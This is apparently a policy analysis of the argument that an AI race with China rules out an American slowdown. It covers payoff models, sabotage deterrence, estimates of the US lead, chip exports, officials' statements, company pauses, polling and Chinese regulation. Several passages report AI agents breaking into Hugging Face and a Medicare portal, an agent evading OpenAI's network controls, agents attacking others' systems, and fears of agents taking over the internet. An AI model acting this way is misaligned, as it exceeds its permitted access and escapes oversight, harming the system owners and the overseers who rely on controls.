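The United States now does better by slowing if China slows (6 rather than 2), and still does better by racing if China races (−1 rather than −4). This is an assurance game, in which each side will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, the United States should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 43 percent chance that China will. If the disaster were worth −90 instead of −10, an 8 percent chance would be enough.

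If a disaster has a payoff of −10, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 20 percent. If the payoff is −90, the threshold is 4 percent. A person who thinks loss of control would be catastrophic but quite unlikely can therefore still favour a mutual slowdown.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence puts the United States and China in this second situation, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race often make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, a state that sees its rival about to win has a reason to attack first. They conclude that a race raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy, and that cooperation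 is achievable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

This case for slowing down requires both governments to believe in the danger. Suppose American leaders put the chance of disaster at 40 percent and Chinese leaders at 5 percent, with a disaster worth −10 to each. China would expect a payoff of 9 from racing alone, so it would race even if it trusted the United States completely. If American leaders knew this, they would race too. Test results that both governments accept could therefore matter as much as trust, and bodies like UK AISI might help supply them.

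The damage to democracy also counts against the second premise. If the United States had to concentrate power over AI in a few hands to win the race, most Americans would value its victory at less than 10, though they would probably still prefer it to a Chinese victory.

### When a bigger disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race however large the disaster they both risk. In standard theory, a company facing an irreversible and risky investment should wait, and should wait longer the more harm a mistake would do. But in the model, a player who waits may come second, and when that would do a player great harm, both race instead.

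The second payoff table shows one way this can happen. If China races, it exposes Americans to the disaster whether or not the United States joins in. The harm from the disaster is then the same under both of America's options, so they differ only in that racing gives the United States some chance of winning, while not racing gives it none.

The expected harm from a disaster no longer cancels out if a second racer adds to the danger, as extra teams usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25 percent when China races alone and 40 percent when both countries race. If a disaster is worth −10, the United States still does slightly better by racing. Slowing down becomes the better choice once a disaster is worse than −20. At −90, the United States gets −22.5 by slowing down and −33 by racing, so it should slow down whatever China does. People who favour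 a one-sided slowdown for safety reasons need to believe something like this, either that American developers add a lot of risk themselves or that a disaster would be far worse than losing to China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence as an alternative. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state aggressively tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage its efforts, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

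In the first payoff table, sabotage would reduce a country's payoff of 10 for racing alone. If sabotage succeeded more than 40 percent of the time and left the racer with nothing, racing alone would be worth less than 6 on average. Each side would then do better by slowing down if the other did, even if both thought AI was completely safe.

For deterrence to work, each side would need to know roughly how far the other had got, agree on what counted as an attempt at domination, and believe that a strike would work. Nuclear deterrence has clearer signals, since a missile launch is much easier to recognise than an overly ambitious training run. A country might also attack because it had misread its rival's progress. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, has written about how the plan would need to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

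Even a weak threat of sabotage is a problem for the race argument, though. An American lead is less valuable if China can destroy it, and the United States would make an attack more likely by announcing that it meant to win.

### How long the lead is

The fourth premise is the easiest to test with numbers, but the available figures measure different things. Several compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

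| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, as reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
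| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the best publicly released models | About 8 months |

The American body, CAISI, and UK AISI assessed the same DeepSeek model, and CAISI found the longer gap. They could both be right, because CAISI used a range of benchmarks while UK AISI's figure covers only hacking. According to NDTV, UK AISI had estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that Chinese models are catching up at hacking.

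None of these figures directly measures the US lead over China. The four-month gap is between open-weight and closed models, and those categories don't match the two countries, since Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed while OpenAI and Google have released open-weight ones. A gap in months can also understate the difference in ability. The four months correspond to eight points on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's models took more than eight months to improve by about as much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

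Estimates of the US lead over China that are based on release dates miss models that only a developer's staff can use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models inside the company for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. To account for this, it adds two months to Epoch AI's average, which brings the estimated lead to about nine months.

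### The gap in chips

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the advantage in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

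The specifications of Chinese chips are improving, according to Epoch AI, but their software has more bugs and worse documentation than Nvidia's. It expects Chinese developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for training for at least the next few years.

The size of a country's chip advantage doesn't determine how many months ahead it is, because a developer can use its chips badly or learn from a better-equipped rival. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones.

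ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It covers distillation and anything else that is cheaper for followers, such as buying training data a few months after the leaders have paid full price. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

### What a one-sided slowdown would use up

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Even one year is longer than any of the average gaps in the table. If the United States paused alone and China kept going at full speed, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. If the United States slowed to half speed instead, the lead would last 14 months.

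If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the full length of the delay. The next table shows how much of a seven-month lead would remain after a delay. A negative number means that China is ahead. The last column assumes, purely as an illustration, that every two months of American delay also delay China by one month.

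| Delay the US accepts | Lead left if China doesn't slow | Lead left if China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | −5 months | 1 month |
| 24 months | −17 months | −5 months |

The United States could perhaps take one extra year alone, but not two. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models doesn't change that.

The type of slowdown also matters. If developers keep building but wait six months longer to release their models, Chinese companies must wait about six months longer to learn from them, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act would cause this kind of delay. Developers would lose sales, but the US lead would shrink little, if at all.

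Limiting computing power would use up more of the lead, but less than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of computing power sets developers back about three months. American developers could therefore halve their computing power and keep more than half of a seven-month lead, but they would gain only about three months for safety work. To gain a year this way, they would have to cut their computing power to about a thirteenth, which would use up almost all of the sixteenfold advantage.

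Before slowing down, the United States could try to lengthen its lead by making its models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes. Better defences would also make Chinese developers less dependent on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

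### Whether the United States could afford it

Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without giving up its advantage over China, because its real advantage is computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. In a year, it would make as much progress as the Chinese company makes in about 23 months, so it could rebuild a seven-month lead in about eight months. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

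Parrack also doubts that going as fast as possible saves time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A lead is of little use if China can steal it overnight, and a steadier pace would give developers time to protect their models from spies.

This is a good reply to someone who treats every lost month as permanent. It works less well against someone who fully accepts the first premise, because if the first country to reach some level of ability could lock in its advantage, the United States might not get eight months to catch up. The argument also assumes that during the slowdown China doesn't get many more chips, and doesn't pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack discusses these possibilities as objections.

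Amodei's position is between Parrack's and the race argument. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on chip sales and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". As head of a leading American developer, he also has a commercial interest in limits that restrict Chinese competitors more than his own company. But his position is consistent if about a year of extra time is enough and the lead over China is about that long.

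Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States was serious about an agreement. If China were still determined to race, he would have the United States resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing the race.

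Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe, and nobody can measure that yet. The United States might be able to take an extra year on its own if it kept its advantage in chips and Chinese developers had less to copy, but on the numbers above, it could not take five.

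## How the China argument has shaped policy and opinion

US officials have cited rivalry with China as a reason not to restrain AI companies since at least July 2025. It is hard to tell whether this is their real reason, because politicians who oppose regulation on other grounds would also have a good motive to say it. Officials' actions when the argument is inconvenient are better evidence of their motives than how often they repeat it.

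### What US officials have said

The administration's July 2025 AI strategy is titled "Winning the Race". In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). A government that wants dominance rather than just a lead will tend to see any slowdown as a loss, however far ahead it is.

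Trump used the argument most forcefully in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

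But Trump also gave reasons that had nothing to do with China. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. He also said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Any of these would be a reason to reject a slowdown even if China had no AI industry, so the race argument probably isn't the main cause of his position, though it makes it easier to defend.

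The argument also didn't stop the administration from taking Anthropic's newest models offline for 18 days in June. Trump has since boasted of it, saying in Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) that the administration stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Officials who believed every week counted might have hesitated to switch off a leading American model, so the administration seems to object more to standing rules than to delay.

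Trump's adviser David Sacks took a similar position. He told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. A voluntary slowdown reduces the American lead as much as a compulsory one, so someone who fully accepted the race argument would have asked them not to slow down.

Trump's description of the US lead doesn't fit the argument well either. "We have a very big lead," he told executives on 29 September, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The race argument requires that lead to be small. If Trump is right, the United States could give up some of it to work on safety, though he may only have been flattering his guests.

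### The Super Intelligence Force

The race is part of the Super Intelligence Force's remit, which is to coordinate federal efforts to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that the force's head, Clayton, is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the SEC and has no background in the technology industry.

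Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that not being first in AI increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first will help the United States deal with them. This argument is reasonable for dangers from an enemy's use of AI, but much less so for loss of control, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were American. Clayton has also rejected a pause because other countries are still developing AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

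The force must report to Trump within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Officials say it will treat industry as the main manager of risk, according to the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter. It will recommend ways to improve the federal response to incidents under existing government powers. Its work could continue after the deadline or move to a government agency.

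Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the report must cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation, as well as cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The charter also reportedly proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

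Reporting a breach would delay a company's next model by a few hours of staff time at most, so requiring it would give China almost nothing. If the force recommends a reporting requirement, the administration probably objects to rules that slow companies down. If the force rejects the requirement and cites China, the real objection is something other than the race with China.

Two House Democrats have already criticised the force. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

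### Selling chips to the rival

Chip policy is the best test of how seriously the administration takes the race, because the United States is much further ahead in computing power than in models. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

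None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals may have done the United States little harm so far. Still, officials were willing to allow the sales. A month after the May count, the same department restricted Anthropic's models, partly because it feared that people in China would use or copy them.

Someone who wants the United States to win the AI race could still favour selling Nvidia's chips to China. Chinese developers who can buy those chips have less reason to help Chinese manufacturers improve their own, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on designing better ones. But this argument works only if the race is a commercial contest lasting many years. If the first country to build much more powerful AI will soon gain a lasting advantage, the number of chips China has now matters more than who supplies them in 2035.

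In November the sales became harder to defend. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

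The race argument could explain Trump's intervention. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and a president who considered the company essential to the American lead might have wanted its founder back. Trump also had personal and political reasons. Huang, who advises him on AI, had cultivated a close relationship with him and shares his view that people exaggerate the risks. Five Democratic senators have said that Americans "deserve to know" why the president intervened.

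The Commerce Department did tighten its controls that month. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. But according to the Times, Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed in 2025, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed the proper procedure.

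Congress is applying the race argument to chips more strictly than the White House. Members of both parties want to add export controls to the annual defence bill, and Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support including chip restrictions in the final version. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Johnson's position is more consistent than the administration's, because he opposes both slowing American AI and selling China the means to catch up.

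### Companies and their nearest rivals

AI companies also argue that they can't slow down alone, but their closest competitors are American. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead, and this would be true even if no Chinese company trained frontier models.

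Seven months later, Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier developers, and uses the same phrase to describe its goal. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face breach. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

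He proposes three steps:

1. Every developer accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, for which they would need government help with the legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to Kumari, Amodei admits that the size of the lead over China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei therefore uses the race argument to limit how long a slowdown can last, whereas Trump uses it to rule out any slowdown.

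In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejects a pause, partly because of China but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

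Other company leaders mostly agreed with the September essay. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. He also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

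Sceptics pointed to the companies' interests. Sacks said the companies faced massive liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value but notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's listing, which The Indian Express says the company is preparing. Alberto also thinks a slowdown would suit the two leading American companies at the moment, because China is too far behind to benefit.

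The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Its criticism contrasts with Trump's earlier claim that only China would be pleased by such efforts.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around OpenAI's network controls, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had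 planned for October, according to Reuters.

The pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without first getting its rivals to agree. The United States lost little, because two weeks is about 7 percent of its seven-month lead over China. The company could lose much more, since two weeks is more than a quarter of the time a leading model usually spends at the top. If companies find it hard to pause, domestic competition is probably a bigger reason than China.

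OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their agents had attacked other people's systems, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits and more bad publicity. Their pauses therefore don't show that a company would hold back a model that had caused no trouble. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting the hold on its largest run.

They also don't show what would happen if only one company slowed down for a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work over the summer, so neither had to hold back for months while its main rival worked at full speed. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. A government that wanted to rely on such pauses would need someone inside the companies to confirm them, as Amodei's first step proposes.

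### What voters think

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. Wiblin reports that four in five, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. He doesn't give the polls' wording, sample or date. The wording could matter a great deal, because someone who supports safety rules "even if" they slow development may not have considered whether China would slow down too.

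A survey experiment could directly measure how the China argument affects public opinion. Pollsters would ask everyone whether the government should slow frontier development, but first tell a random half that China would carry on. With about 1,600 people in each half, they would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They could add a third group, told that China had agreed to slow down too, to measure how much support depends on an agreement.

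The midterm elections of 3 November provide evidence of voters' views on data centres but not on China. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues say the same question covered AI as well as data centres. If so, the 56 percent includes people worried about AI in general as well as people worried about their electricity bills.

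Voters could also name more than one issue as a major factor, so the poll doesn't show that AI changed 56 percent of votes, or even many. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy came higher on voters' lists. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans.

Opposition to local data centres was clearer. In the NBC poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new one in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports large majorities against them. Ballots in ten states included 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, which cites a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC. Voters went against the industry on all but one. Another tracker showed only 33 restrictive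 measures passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted.

Trump had linked opposition to data centres with China seven weeks before the vote, but this doesn't seem to have helped the industry much. These votes are a weak test of the race argument, though, because someone who wants the United States to beat China can still vote against a local data centre and expect the company to build it in another county.

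Politicians have noticed the opposition. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". He later announced that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits, but still lost the election. State limits on data centres slow the growth of American computing power, even if voters support them for reasons unrelated to frontier AI.

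Democrats won the national House vote by 56 percent to 42, the biggest win for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). The final seat count is still uncertain. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports one count of 258 Democratic seats on 23 November and another of at least 259 two days later.

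Three seats are still undecided. A Democrat leads by 324 votes in a Minnesota district where officials are due to certify a recount on 8 December, and Louisiana holds two runoffs on 12 December. Democrats should end up with 259 to 262 seats, which could slightly reduce the number of Republicans needed to override a veto.

### Europe's different worry

European governments have also drawn back from regulating AI, but China seems to have had little to do with it. Chatham House attributes the EU's shift towards "competitiveness" to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. France and Germany had already cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, which include frontier models.

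In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026. The delay therefore mainly helped companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. That fits a worry about growth better than a fear of losing a race to build the most powerful model.

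Chatham House finds that the British government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment with the United States. A minister who delayed an AI bill for that reason would be more concerned about the United States than about China. The argument about a race with China may still affect Europe indirectly, because an American administration that thinks AI rules help China is more likely to retaliate against countries that adopt them.

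### Conviction, bargaining or lobbying

Officials might use the race argument because they believe it, because refusing to slow down could win concessions from China, or because it helps companies that have lobbied them. These explanations can all be partly true, but each would lead officials to behave differently.

| Explanation | What officials should do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Keep advanced chips from China even when American companies lose sales | Mixed: Commerce approved the H200 sales, then tightened other controls in November |
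| Bargaining | Refuse to slow down alone, but offer to if China does the same | Little, because private offers stay private |
| Lobbying | Invoke China against rules that companies dislike, and forget it when companies want to sell there | The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang |

Sincere belief in the race with China explains the language of the Action Plan and probably explains why Clayton makes the same case in interviews as the president. It explains the chip sales less well. An official could believe that selling chips helps to win the race, but then there should be an analysis from late 2025 comparing what China would gain with what Nvidia would earn. If the Commerce Department wrote one before approving the sales, that would be good evidence that the belief is sincere.

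Bargaining is the hardest motive to detect, since a government that is bluffing behaves like a sincere one until the other side makes an offer. Trump has begun talks on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, so the explanation isn't far-fetched. Wiblin thinks that tighter chip controls would strengthen the American position if the United States ever wanted a treaty. On that view, an administration planning to bargain would have withheld chips and asked for something in return for them. Records of the talks could show whether it did.

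Lobbying explains the chip sales much better than it explains the refusal to slow down. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, but Trump rejected it. Nvidia, which sells more chips when developers build faster, sided with him. Trump may have listened to Nvidia over the other four companies, or he may already have agreed with its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

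From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand licensing files, meeting records and correspondence between Nvidia and the administration. The order of events in those files would help show how much lobbying influenced the decision to allow H200 sales. Lobbying mattered less than it seems if Commerce officials recommended the sales before Huang began to lobby, and a good deal more if they advised against the sales on security grounds and the White House overruled them after a call from Huang.

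## Whether China could join a slowdown, and how it could be checked

An American official willing to accept a slowdown if China did the same would still need to know whether Beijing could make its developers comply and whether outsiders would notice if it didn't. Beijing could probably enforce compliance, since it already decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use. Outsiders would notice a very large violation, but most methods for catching a smaller one are still in development.

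### How China regulates its developers

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration for any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. The developer tests its own model, or hires a firm to do it, and sends the results to the agency's provincial office. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, according to the agency.

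Companies must also enter their algorithms in a registry, which began in 2022 with the systems that recommend videos and news. Together, the registry and the filings give Chinese officials a list of who offers which model to the public, and no US federal agency has a similar list.

The tests are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, beginning with breaches of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Testers draw 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The standard also mentions models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can take over a company's network. CAISI's results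 for DeepSeek suggest that the tests don't check resistance to attack very rigorously either.

Newer rules also deal with what users see. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in its metadata. Rules on humanlike services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents as the deadline approached, so Beijing can evidently get very large companies to withdraw a product.

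China's Cyberspace Administration doesn't publish how many people it has testing AI models. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times that a special team from the agency had audited the company's model in its conference room. The company failed at first, got no clear explanation, and took months to pass. Officials who know which political topics are forbidden may not know how to test a model's hacking ability on a simulated computer network.

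### Who works on the larger dangers

China's official thinking about severe risks is ahead of its binding rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, now covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is only guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

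The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to UK AISI. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association served mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. It had no testing staff comparable to UK AISI's.

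Some of its members do test for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published test results for recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biology, deception and self-replication. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". China therefore has people who could help check a slowdown, but they don't work for the agency that can stop a release. CAISI, which tests models for the US government, can't stop a release either.

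The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a very capable model for its own use without review. Beijing would need a new rule on training, but could probably impose one quickly. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. If the agency can order companies not to buy a chip, it can probably also limit how they use the chips they already have.

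Provincial governments are a weaker point, because a province that has paid for a data centre would have a reason to overlook what happens inside it. In Mann's terms, Beijing can issue an order using despotic power, but it needs infrastructural power to find every cluster (a group of chips that work together).

### Superintelligence or wide use

How much China would give up by joining a slowdown depends on what its leaders want from AI. A limit on the largest training runs would matter little if they mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, but a great deal if they want to build superintelligence before anyone else.

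China's official policy is mostly aimed at wide use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China's chip purchases also suggest this focus. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably buy every foreign chip it could get. However, Bessent has an interest in playing down the sales, and Nvidia has halted its H200 shipments.

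The Chinese government and Chinese companies have also stated larger ambitions. The government's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Beijing has published no national programme to build either, but it could run one in secret or adopt one later. A company might also build AGI or superintelligence without government direction.

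The public evidence better supports the view that China is prioritising the wide use of AI. Even so, the United States could not rely on China keeping that priority, because the data centres built for wide use would also let it switch to developing frontier AI.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and President Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Fudan University (2026) says the meeting brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* notes that the summit's new trade boards seem to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls out of their discussions.

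At their September summit in Washington, the two presidents made the US-China dialogue on AI official and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held a first session on AI during trade talks that month, according to the Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The governments couldn't agree on what to call the subject. The White House says that both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and kept writing "AI" in its own list of results.

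On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general call for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

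| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | One session in September, another planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | No public sign by mid-November that it was operating |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Absent from the published lists of results | Planned |
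| Human control | No major military operation without a person | AI should always stay under human control | Spoken agreement only |

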